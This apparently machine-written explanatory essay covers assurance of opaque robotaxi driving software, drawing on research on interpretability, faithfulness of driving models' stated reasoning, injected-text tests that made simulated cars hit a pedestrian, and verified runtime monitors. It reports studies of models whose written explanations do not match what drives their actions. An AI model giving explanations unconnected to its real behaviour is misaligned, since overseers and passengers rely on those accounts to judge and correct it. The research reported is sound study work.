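# Opaque driving software and what external testing can assure

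## Driving software and the people who must judge it

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of the driving in a vehicle, within stated conditions and without human supervision. Companies including Waymo in the United States and Baidu in China run taxi services on these systems, in many cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Much of the software consists of neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. Nobody can guarantee how the software will perform on every road. The question is how much good reason, if any, people outside the company can have to trust it anyway.

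A guarantee, in the strict sense, is a proof that a stated bad outcome cannot occur, or cannot occur above a stated rate, under stated assumptions. Assurance is justified confidence, short of proof, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Medicines and airline pilots come with assurance but no guarantee, and people rely on both. Driving software is a harder case because most of those who want assurance cannot see how the system works, and the company that sees the most has a financial interest in the result. Public confidence is low. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 13% of US drivers trusted riding in automated vehicles. That figure measures the vehicles' reputation, which can be better or worse than their driving.

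### Automation levels and operating conditions

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels according to how the work divides between human and machine. At Levels 0 and 1, a person does most of the driving, with help on steering or speed at most. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, describes the higher levels. At Level 2, which includes General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, the driver must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. A Level 3 car needs no constant supervision in specified conditions, but someone must sit in the driver's seat and take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the automation does all the driving under certain conditions without human supervision. Level 5, driving under all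 conditions without human input, does not exist yet.

The important distinction for judging safety is between Level 2 and the levels above it. At Level 2, a human is part of the safety system. If the software misreads a junction, the driver is supposed to notice and correct it. A good record at Level 2 therefore reflects both the software and the driver, and nobody can tell from it how the software would have performed alone. The same caution applies to a robotaxi being tested with a safety driver aboard. Without a safety driver, as in Waymo's Level 4 service, the system has to catch its own errors or rely on luck and the reactions of other people on the road.

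The conditions in which a Level 4 system is meant to drive, including roads, speeds and weather, are called its operational design domain. For example, a domain might include a city's surface streets by day and night but exclude snow. Any safety claim about a Level 4 car applies only to a particular domain. The car must also detect when it is about to leave that domain, for instance when fog comes down, and bring itself to a safe stop if necessary.

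Domains also grow, sometimes quickly. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company was making this expansion within a single week in October 2026, in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area. New districts can bring junctions and local driving habits that the earlier evidence covers only in part. Somebody, usually the company, has to judge how much of that evidence still applies.

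### Driverless service in late 2026

Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had public driverless service in 14 US cities by early September. In October, Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* put the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars.

Baidu's Apollo Go is China's largest operator, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026) reports that Apollo Go logged about 34 million kilometres of autonomous driving in the third quarter of 2026 and had reached 30 cities worldwide by October. It runs a fully driverless commercial service in Dubai but is still testing in London, and the published kilometres do not separate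 commercial driving from testing. Its rival Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, according to Pony AI's quarterly results filing in Hong Kong, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

### What the software does

Driving software has to perceive what is around the car, predict what other road users will do, plan a path, and control the steering, throttle and brakes to follow it. In the older, modular design, a separate piece of software does each of these four jobs and passes its results to the next.

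Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second (about 27 mph) on a street with one lane each way. A cyclist is 35 metres ahead, riding in the same direction at 5 metres per second, and a van is parked at the kerb 20 metres beyond the cyclist. If nobody changes speed, the car draws level with the cyclist after five seconds. By then the cyclist is beside the van and has swung out into the car's lane to get round it.

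In a modular system, the perception module turns raw data from cameras and other sensors into a list that might include a cyclist with her position and speed, a stationary van, and a stretch of drivable road. A detailed stored map often supplies the lane lines and kerbs in advance. The prediction module forecasts several seconds of movement. It might give an 80% chance that the cyclist pulls out around the van and 20% that she stops behind it. The planning module uses that forecast to plan a manoeuvre, in this case slowing to follow the cyclist. The car needs only gentle braking to slow by 7 metres per second over four seconds, which leaves 21 metres between it and the cyclist. The control layer converts the plan into commands to the brakes and steering.

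This arrangement is attractive because engineers can read what each module passes to the next. If the car passes the cyclist too closely, an engineer can check the log to see whether the list included her, whether the forecast allowed for her pulling out, and whether the planner left enough room. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) credits the modular design with simpler debugging and with letting engineers replace one component without changing the rest. However, the perception module is usually a neural network itself, so an engineer can see from the log that it missed the cyclist, but not why.

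Hand-offs between modules also lose information. Suppose the cyclist glances over her shoulder before she pulls out. The cameras record the glance, but if the perception module passes on only a label, a position and a speed, the prediction module never receives it. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call these interfaces brittle. They add that developers may tune a perception module to score well at detecting objects even when that score has little bearing on how well the car plans.

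End-to-end design is meant to address this problem. The developer trains the whole system at once, from sensor data to driving decision, and adjusts all of it to improve the resulting driving. In imitation learning, the most common method, training uses recordings of human driving and adjusts the network's internal numbers until its output comes close to what the human did. In reinforcement learning, the system tries different actions, typically in simulation, and training reinforces those that score well. Some systems use both methods.

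On the street with the van, such a system takes in the camera images, the car's speed and its route, and outputs a path for the next few seconds that slows the car behind the cyclist. If glances over the shoulder tended to come before swerves in the training data, the network may now respond to them without an engineer having to think of it. But it might equally have learned that human drivers in the recordings slowed down near vans of that shape. A network that had learned about cyclists and one that had learned about vans would both brake correctly here, so an observer who saw only this street could not tell them apart. They would behave differently on an empty stretch of road where a cyclist swerves round a pothole.

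Guan and colleagues describe a further weakness of imitation. Once the car departs from what the human experts did, it enters situations that are rare in its training data, and its errors can compound. Careful drivers slow down early, so their recordings contain few examples of what to do when the car is at full speed and already too close to a swerving cyclist.

According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), end-to-end systems have fewer components than modular ones and are closer to the way people perceive and act at the same time, but they are hard to interpret. In practice the two designs overlap. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes one method that goes straight from an image, some measurements and a high-level command to an action, with no separate perception or prediction step. Other methods also train the network on side tasks,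 such as detecting objects or estimating depth, partly to make it easier to interpret. Guan and colleagues call a system end-to-end if its parts are trained to improve the final plan, whether or not it has intermediate steps. An engineer working on one of these hybrids may see a box drawn around a cyclist on a screen. The box is evidence that the network detected the cyclist, but it is harder to establish whether the plan depended on that detection.

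It is often unclear from outside which design a given robotaxi uses. Guan and colleagues excluded purely proprietary systems from their survey when too few technical details were available for comparison, so the research literature is a better guide to possible designs than to those in use. Companies do describe their methods in outline. Pony AI, for example, tells investors that its driving software first learns basic skills and then trains by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic. An outsider can identify the general type of system from this description, but would need far more detail to predict what it will do beside a parked van.

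### Who has to judge, and what they can see

Software is opaque to a person who cannot explain or predict its behaviour from what they can see, so the same software may be opaque to one person but not to another.

The developer has the most information about its driving software. It holds the code, the training data, the sensor logs and the results of its own tests, including the near misses that never become crash reports. It can also produce more evidence than any outsider. Baidu says its Apollo World simulator can generate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day, according to ChinaTechNews.com. But the developer also has the strongest interest in a favourable verdict.

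Regulators decide who may operate, but the information they routinely receive is limited. California has required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report crashes since 2014, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, has required similar reports since 2021. The IIHS points out that these companies need not report how many miles they drove, which is needed to calculate a crash rate, or whether a human was driving. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but the IIHS found that other companies do not. In other cases, the crash count is missing. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told a business summit in November 2026 that robotaxis are roughly ten times safer than human drivers, but Gasgoo's report of the speech gives Apollo Go's kilometres without a count of its crashes, so readers cannot use it to check the ratio.

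Another agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, oversees taxi-like services in the state and receives data on rides. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses these data to report that Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, and that its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Such data show how much service there is, which is useful background for a safety judgement but cannot replace it.

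An independent tester, such as a university laboratory, can see what the car does in the situations the tester sets up, but normally cannot see the code or the training data. Liu and colleagues, most of them at the University of Michigan, found that companies have disclosed only limited information about their internal testing and that the details of the test protocols are mostly not public. They also write that no systematic programme of third-party testing exists. They propose a black-box test, which uses only the vehicle's behaviour. This still requires a vehicle or a working copy of its software, and robotaxi operators do not generally sell their cars to the public, so the tester will usually need the company's cooperation.

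Insurers see how many claims are made, how large they are, and who was at fault. They have a reason to estimate risk accurately, because they lose money if they underestimate it. Pony AI reported that, after its latest renewal, insuring one of its newest robotaxis cost about 40% of what it costs to insure a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50% in 2025. This is real evidence, but the company chose to publish the ratio, and premiums reflect commercial terms and the insurer's expected costs as well as the frequency of crashes. They do not reflect harm that never leads to a claim.

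Cities learn how the cars behave locally from police and fire crews who encounter them at incidents and from residents who complain when one blocks a junction. In California, though, state agencies issue the operating permits, so a city can know a good deal about the cars' behavior and still have little say in whether they run.

Other road users must also judge the car, though unlike its passengers they did not choose to be involved. A cyclist may have a few seconds to decide whether to pull out in front of it. She can see that the car is slowing, but not whether it is slowing for her, which version of the software it runs, or whether this street was added to its operating domain last week.

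## What is hidden in driving software, and from whom

How opaque driving software is depends on the question as well as the observer. An engineer may not know why a network missed a cyclist, while an insurer who knows nothing about neural networks may forecast next year's claims quite well. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, a report on a 2024 seminar, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues note that an engineer, a safety investigator and a member of the public may need very different explanations of the same system.

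Complex software is harder to understand, but it need not be opaque. A fleet's routing program may have a million lines, and its engineers can still trace any route back to the rule that produced it. Random behaviour need not be opaque either. If a car chooses between two equally quick routes by a coin toss, nobody can predict its next turn, but anyone who knows about the coin understands the behaviour and can predict that the car will go left half the time. A door sensor that fails once in a hundred closings because of a known loose wire is unreliable but not opaque.

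Being able to explain a system does not make it safe. If a car brakes only for objects more than a metre wide, anyone can understand the rule and work out that the car will hit a cyclist in its path. Conversely, a car that nobody can explain may have an excellent record over millions of miles. An outsider can use that record to predict the average result of more driving of the same sort, but it helps much less in predicting what the car will do at a particular junction or in a city where it has never driven. The car is therefore fairly transparent to someone who wants to predict next year's crash rate in a city where it already drives, such as Phoenix, but opaque to someone who wants to know what it will do beside a particular van.

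### Networks that their makers cannot explain

In the older IEEE Spectrum article *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, the computer scientist Philip Koopman imagines engineers teaching a car to avoid pedestrians by having people in orange safety shirts stand around it. The network might learn to recognise arms and legs, or just orange shirts. Publishing the code would not show which, because the code mostly describes how the network learns. What it has learned is stored in millions or billions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, so even the developer cannot tell. Testing the car with someone in a grey shirt would answer this one question, but only if somebody thought to ask it.

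Researchers have begun to examine the inside of driving networks with tools such as the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the driving network's internal numbers as a combination of a few active "features". They then check which scenes activate each feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) applies this tool to a small research model with a single camera. Groups of features that tended to activate together sorted scenes into going straight, turning left and turning right with 98.3% accuracy, but the route instruction is one of the model's inputs, which makes this result less impressive. The other experiments are more informative. Editing only the camera image, for instance by changing a traffic light, altered the activation of particular features. Turning single features up or down shifted the planned path sideways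 or changed the braking in a predictable way.

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, used the same tool on published end-to-end models. They found that suppressing features linked to errors improved scores for avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. Both teams needed full access to the network.

A feature that represents a hazard may still have little effect on the driving. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 model on pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. Given one scene with the obstacle and one without, a simple readout of the model's internal visual data could tell which was which 99.8% of the time. Yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle. In a further test with a vehicle stopped in the lane, the simulated car hit it in 13 of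 the 24 scenes where it had to brake to avoid a collision.

The team traced the cause to the car's recent speed. Removing the speed history changed the planned distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. When the researchers fed the obstacle's exact position into the step that generates the path, without any retraining, the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, so the model was capable of planning a stop.

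This explanation helps engineers see what to repair and why ordinary recordings can be falsely reassuring. In real scenes with an object ahead but no need to brake, only 2.5% of the model's planned paths ran into the object. Scenes in which the car must brake for a stationary obstacle are rare in both test recordings and training data.

### Models that state their reasons

Alpamayo-1.5 is a vision-language-action model, a type that writes a short text about the scene and then outputs a path. Beside the van, such a model might write "slow down because a cyclist is about to pull out". If the text explained the path, the software would be less opaque to everybody, including passengers and regulators with no access to the network. But the text might accompany the path without explaining it, a risk that *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, calls post-hoc rationalisation. *More Than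 Meets the Eye?* (2025) proposed that current training fails to tie the plan to the reasoning and lets models take shortcuts from other text inputs instead.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from Uber's AV Labs, compared the text and actions of a model called ORION in the CARLA driving simulator and found agreement of 74% to 100%, depending on the situation and the distance. Changing the text while holding everything else fixed showed that the text influenced ORION's driving but its meaning did not. When the researchers inserted a passage that ORION had produced while braking, the planned distance over the next three seconds fell at 81.9% of time steps, by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words of that passage into nonsense had almost the same effect, at 81.4% of steps and 0.43 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect of the original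 passage.

Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, changed its planned path in response to inserted text. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian or a car ahead shortened the planned two-second path by 0.35 to 0.39 metres, and text about accelerating lengthened it slightly. Over 5.9 seconds of simulated driving, the false warning about a car left the vehicle 20 metres short of where it would otherwise have been.

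If a driving model's text really influences its actions, a mistake in the text can affect braking. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and repeatedly inserted a message that the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it had always stopped without the message. It crashed in three of four trials when the pedestrian was in the middle of the lane, and never crashed when a stopped car filled the lane. These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads, because CARLA's simulated images are unlike the real footage on which Nvidia trained the model.

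Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used recordings of real driving instead and got less favorable results for Alpamayo-1.5. Rewriting the decision in its text moved the path at most 19% as far as blanking its cameras did. Of the four models they tested, it still responded most consistently to the text's meaning. The paths of ORION and another model, AutoVLA, changed more when the text was deleted or replaced with filler (16% of the camera effect on average) than when its meaning was changed (3%).

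The same team also checked whether a model that announced a move to the left or right ended up on that side. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. The measure is rough, since a small nudge to the left on a right-hand bend could count as a contradiction. But Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths ended within a centimetre of each other at the median, which bends alone are unlikely to explain.

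AutoVLA's text was usually right about the direction of the path, but changing what the text said made little difference to the path. Presumably both follow from the same camera images and route instructions. The text may be good enough for a passenger who wants to know which way the car is about to move, but an investigator who wants to know why it moved needs more. In an unfamiliar scene, little keeps the text and the path in agreement.

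Cercola and colleagues also tested the reasoning in Alpamayo-1.5. Swapping the reasoning text between 120 clips of real driving changed the planned distance less than any other change they tried. In simulation, they turned a stopped vehicle from in line with the lane to broadside across it. The share of reasoning texts calling for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. The three studies describe the link between reasoning and driving in this model as anything from "weak" to "strong", but their measurements are compatible. They show that the reasoning text has some effect, which is small compared with that of the cameras or the car's recent speed.

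Training may strengthen the link between a model's stated reasoning and its planned path. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, had an annotator compare 200 samples from Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The planned paths often improved even where the reasoning had not changed or had got worse. The team then trained a model with rewards for text that fits the scene, is coherent and matches the path. Its faithfulness scores rose by 4% over one standard training method and 18% over another. The researchers point out that a model can pass these checks and still compute its path in a way the text does not describe. The same limit applies to monitors that compare text and path while the car is driving, such as the one in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026). They can warn of a mismatch, but finding a match proves little about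 what caused the path.

All of this work used research models that outsiders can download or build. On a robotaxi, the same experiments would need the company's permission.

### Different behaviour in the same situation

Liu and colleagues describe deep-learning models as inherently nondeterministic, meaning that the same situation can produce different behaviour. Some of this variation is deliberate, as when Alpamayo-1.5 generates its paths by random sampling. A developer can, however, hold the random numbers constant. When Nguyen and colleagues did this and fed three models their own unaltered text, the planned paths did not change in any of 24 control experiments. But when Alpamayo-1.5 kept driving in the simulator, matched runs differed by an average of 0.6 metres after 5.9 seconds.

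The simulator may cause some of the variation. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), pedestrians in CARLA move at random even when the tester has fixed the random seed. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which about a third of driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky, meaning that a repeat might give a different result with nothing changed.

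An outside tester on a real track has less control over a test than the developer. She cannot set the random numbers or put a dummy cyclist in exactly the same place and light twice. If the car fails one time in ten, it will probably pass a single run. The main remedy is to repeat the test, which lets her estimate the failure rate. Access to the logs would also help her tell whether the car, the track or the simulator had varied.

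### Secrecy and the Cruise crash

Companies also keep code, training data and test results to themselves. Troubitsyna and colleagues found that the industry tends to treat training data as a competitive edge, which makes the models harder to evaluate. Because the developer has this information and outsiders don't, disclosure fully solves the problem for whatever the company discloses. The disclosure need not be public. Koopman told IEEE Spectrum that engineering representatives in aviation work inside the manufacturers under nondisclosure agreements.

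The best-known case involves Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it as it tried to pull over. Within about five weeks, Cruise published a recall notice that clearly explained why. The software had wrongly classed the crash as a side impact, and it was programmed to respond by getting out of traffic.

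Cruise staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the day after the crash. The department later said that they had shown video only up to the first stop, while Cruise said it had played the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to rely on the full video to inform officials. Connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly, and the staff did not point out the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

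On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise halted driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned in November. A year later the company admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The bad decision to pull over was a software failure that better testing might have caught. But no advance in explaining neural networks would have told the regulators about the dragging, which the company could have disclosed in one spoken sentence. The case also shows the risk of letting a company choose what to disclose, and is a reason to give regulators direct access to the recordings.

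### New releases

An outsider's findings about one version of the software may not hold for the next. Nguyen and colleagues found that inserted text had three to five times as strong an effect on Alpamayo-1.5 as on an earlier version, Alpamayo-R1. Anyone who had tested only the earlier model would have badly underestimated how much a false statement could influence the later one.

After retraining a network, the developer knows what it changed but cannot identify every resulting change in behaviour by inspecting the network. Passengers and city officials may not know about the update at all. Telling them the version number and date would take little effort, but it would not show how the new version drives, so someone has to test again. New releases also complicate any safety claim based on miles driven, because several versions may have driven those miles.

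### Licensing an opaque human driver

Human drivers are also opaque. An examiner can pass a learner after a short drive without being able to explain how her brain works, and people's accounts of why they braked are not always reliable. Opacity alone therefore does not disqualify people from driving.

A short driving test works because the examiner already knows a lot about people. The learner has had sixteen years or more of seeing, walking and judging the speed of traffic. If she slows for a cyclist in a red coat, she will slow for one in a blue coat, so the examiner doesn't need to check both. Koopman's example of the orange shirts shows why the same inference is unsafe for a neural network. A blind spot in Waymo's software could also do more harm than a learner's, because it could be present in about 4,000 cars at once.

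A tester can do things to software that she can't do to a person. She can run one scene a thousand times, remove a single object from it, or delete the car's memory of its own speed. People get licences without fully explaining how they drive, which is a good reason not to demand a full explanation before any car may drive, but does not justify giving software the same test. Liu and colleagues propose a test that borrows from the driving exam and adds a statistical estimate of the crash rate.

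### Crashes in ordinary conditions

Liu and colleagues also argue that black-box failures can happen during routine driving as well as in rare situations. They cite Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, for the finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes occur with no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. The paper's main text does not contain that figure. The closest figures are two separate percentages in its supplementary material. Of 2,100 crashes, 93.5% happened on a road without works, obstructions or similar problems, and 94.4% involved "no dangerous driver behavior".

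The two separate shares give only a range for the share of crashes that meet both conditions. If the 6.5% with a road problem and the 5.6% with a behaviour problem are entirely different crashes, 87.9% meet both conditions. If every crash with a behaviour problem also had a road problem, 93.5% do. So "over 90%" may or may not be true of the full set, which includes 1,001 crashes of vehicles with Level 2 driver assistance. The claim holds for a smaller group of 548 crashes of Level 4 vehicles in California, where the two shares are 97.3% and 94.7%, so at least 92.0% must meet both conditions.

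A crash recorded under "normal" road conditions with "no dangerous driver behavior" was not necessarily unremarkable. The researchers recorded weather and light separately from road conditions, and 13% of the 548 crashes did not happen in clear weather, while 24% did not happen in daylight. "No dangerous driver behavior" covers what remained after they took out inattention, ramps and defective equipment. They counted driving the wrong way or into the opposing lane under another heading, so this category could still include a crash of that kind. People were also driving some of the Level 4 vehicles, including in 72% of the cases where one ran into the back of another vehicle.

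By the same definition, 98.6% of human drivers' crashes happened on normal roads, a higher share than for the automated vehicles. For both people and software, most crashes happen on normal roads because most driving does. The finding is a good reason to test ordinary driving as well as rare emergencies. To learn whether the software is unusually likely to fail in ordinary conditions, one would need to know how many miles it drove in them.

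## What a guarantee would require

A mathematical proof can cover situations that nobody thought to test and that no car has ever met, which raises the question of whether engineers could prove driving software safe instead. They have done this for other programs. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) cites seL4, the core of an operating system. Its roughly 10,000 lines of code needed about 200,000 lines of handwritten proof, which took 25 to 30 person-years. Reducing that labour would help with driving software, but it is not the main obstacle.

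### One claim in four forms

People often use "guarantee", "assurance", "certification" and "confidence" interchangeably, for example when discussing the claim that a particular car will not hit a pedestrian at a particular crossing.

An engineer could guarantee that the car won't hit anyone who steps into the road, but only under certain assumptions. Suppose the car approaches at no more than 12 metres per second (about 27 mph), detects everyone who steps out, starts braking within half a second, and then slows by at least 4 metres per second every second. Suppose also that nobody steps out less than 30 metres in front of it. Then it cannot hit anyone. The guarantee no longer holds if any of these assumptions fails.

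Assurance requires good evidence but not proof. A tester might report that the car stopped in all 300 staged crossings, that it has a good record in such situations, and that she found no weakness in its design. A collision is still possible, but she has given reasons to think it unlikely, and others can examine those reasons.

Certification is a decision by an authorized body that a car meets the body's standard for crossings and can therefore drive in a particular area. The body may rely on a proof, on tests or only on the company's paperwork, so the assurance a certificate gives depends on the standard and on how the body checked that the car meets it.

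Confidence is how sure somebody is. A passenger who has crossed this junction fifty times without incident may feel certain that the car will stop, with very little evidence about rare cases. An engineer who has read a valid proof may still lack confidence, because she doubts that the sensors detect everyone. (Statisticians also use the word in a narrower, technical sense.)

### The argument against a general guarantee

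A general guarantee would be a proof that the car is safe on every road where it is meant to drive. It would need four things, and nobody can currently supply all of them:

- a complete specification of safe driving
- a model of the road and everyone on it
- a proof that the car perceives its surroundings correctly
- software that stays as it was when somebody proved it safe

Without a specification, there is nothing definite to prove. "Never collide" is precise, but no software can achieve it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car that is surrounded by others and cannot stop one of them from driving into it. Adding exceptions soon leads to words like "reasonable", which are hard to define mathematically. A partial specification can still be useful. A proof that a car never runs into the vehicle in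 front would be valuable even if it covered nothing else, but it would not be a general guarantee. For example, a rule about following distances would not have stopped the Cruise car from dragging a pedestrian.

A model of the road has to allow for whatever other people might do, including accidents such as a mattress falling off a car's roof. A proof can do this by assuming limits on what happens, without predicting it. For example, the assumption that no car brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared covers countless manoeuvres. But the limits are hard to choose. Anybody on a pavement could step into the road at any moment, so a car that allowed for everything physically possible could hardly move. Designers therefore choose tighter limits, which people sometimes break.

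Jackson and colleagues gave two reasons why perception is hard to prove correct. Developers use machine learning for perception because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels are a pedestrian, so there is no specification to check a network against. Verification tools also could not handle networks of the necessary size. The tools have improved since 2021, but the specification is still missing. It may be best to check physical evidence that the road is empty, whatever the objects beside it are, instead of trying to prove perception correct. Even perfect perception would not be enough. In the tests by Cercola and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5's internal data registered the obstacle, but most of its planned paths still ran into it.

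The requirement for unchanging software is the weakest part of the argument. A proof applies to one exact set of network weights, and retraining changes them. But a computer can repeat a proof much faster than a fleet can repeat its test miles, and engineers can focus the proof on a small component that rarely changes. The remaining problem is mostly practical, since an outside assessor would need access to every new release.

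The argument succeeds against a general guarantee, because each good reply either narrows the claim or adds an assumption. Conditional guarantees are still possible, and researchers have produced several.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, at the driving-technology company Mobileye, tried to express the legal duty to take reasonable care mathematically. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash, which is a weaker aim than never being in one. It formalises five common-sense rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

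The rule about hitting someone from behind shows the method. Two cars are travelling along a single lane. In the worst case, the leader brakes hard while the follower accelerates until it reacts, and then brakes only moderately. The follower needs a gap of at least

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the follower's speed, u is the leader's speed and t is the follower's response time. The follower accelerates at no more than a during that time and then brakes at no less than b. The leader brakes at no more than B, which is greater than b. The first three terms add up to the distance the follower covers before it stops, and the last term is the distance the leader covers. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

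Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Both cars are travelling at 12 metres per second. The response time is half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. During the response time, the follower travels 6 metres at its original speed, plus 0.25 metres because it accelerates. It is then travelling at 13 metres per second and needs another 21.1 metres to stop. The leader stops in 9 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 6 + 0.25 + 21.1 − 9, or about 18.4 metres.

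The proof that this gap is enough has two parts. First, if the cars' speeds ever match, the leader brakes harder than the follower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula keeps it above zero at both. The second part is an argument by induction. The follower sets off only when the gap is safe. Whenever the gap falls below the minimum, the follower must respond within time t and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. It therefore cannot hit the leader during these episodes or between them. In heavier traffic, the car calculates a separate limit for each neighbouring vehicle and obeys the strictest.

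The result depends on the assumed values, as the following table shows for a car that was keeping the 18.4-metre gap.

| What actually happens | Gap the car needed |
|---|---|
| Everything is as assumed | 18.4 m |
| The leader brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 20.2 m |
| The follower manages only 3 m/s² on a wet road | 25.4 m |
| The leader hits a wall and stops dead | 27.4 m |
| The follower takes one second to respond | 28.5 m |

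If the leader brakes at 10 metres per second squared, the follower can hit it at about 3.8 metres per second (8 mph) while obeying the rule. A developer could assume that the leader can brake much harder (a larger B). At the extreme, the car would treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject because traffic could not flow normally. Slower responses and weaker brakes are the larger risks in this example, and the developer can measure and control both because they are properties of the automated car.

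The rules for pedestrians are similar but use different numbers. With a half-second delay and acceleration and deceleration both limited to 2 metres per second squared, a person standing in a residential street needs half a metre of clearance. The same formula gives about 5 metres for a person running at 10 kilometres per hour, although the paper's figure is 15.

When the car has a green light at a crossing, it may assume that a pedestrian on the pavement will stay there. If she steps out 30 metres ahead, the car must brake, and with the values above it can stop. At 10 metres, it will hit her without having broken any rule. The car may also assume that a child hidden behind a parked vehicle will not run out. RSS can therefore prove only that the car will not be responsible for hitting a pedestrian at the crossing. Lawyers and insurers may find that useful, but a parent wants to know how often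 children run out and whether the car slows down in case they do.

All of this assumes that the car correctly detects where everybody is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing errors separately. Their target is at most one dangerous sensing error per billion hours, and testing a single system to that standard would take more than a billion hours of driving. They propose three sensing systems based on different technologies, with a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each system makes each kind of error (missing a real danger or reporting a false one) at most once in 100,000 hours, and the systems fail independently, the majority will be wrong about 0.6 times per billion hours. Developers could then test each system on roughly 100,000 hours of recordings.

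The weak point is the assumption that cameras and radar fail largely independently. This assumption reduces the testing required to a practical amount, but that amount is too small to check the assumption. The paper allows for some correlation and argues plausibly that the sensors have different weaknesses, since bad weather affects cameras and stray metal objects affect radar. But if joint failures were 1,000 times as common as independence implies, the error rate would be 600 times the target, and 100,000 hours of recordings would probably still not contain a single joint failure.

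### Checking each action at run time

Another approach leaves the main software unproved and puts a small, verified program between it and the controls. This monitor checks each action the software proposes and can block it or substitute a safer one. The Boeing 777 uses a version of this idea, with a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one, based on the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the 747's known limits.

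Cars are harder because the monitor also needs to know what is on the road. Jackson and colleagues want a monitor that is simple enough to verify, intervenes only when necessary, and catches real dangers. They argue that a conventional monitor can do only two of the three. For example, a crude monitor might use lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and brake when a certain share of the laser points are close. Depending on the share, it will either stop for snowflakes or miss a motorcycle. Distinguishing the two requires perception software that is too complex to verify. Jackson and colleagues make the same criticism of RSS, whose checks use the car's full perception system.

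In their design, certified control, the main software has to find evidence that its action is safe. The monitor only has to check that evidence, and checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. They call the package of evidence a certificate, though it is unrelated to official certification. It contains the proposed action and selected raw sensor readings, which the sensors sign digitally so that the main software cannot alter them.

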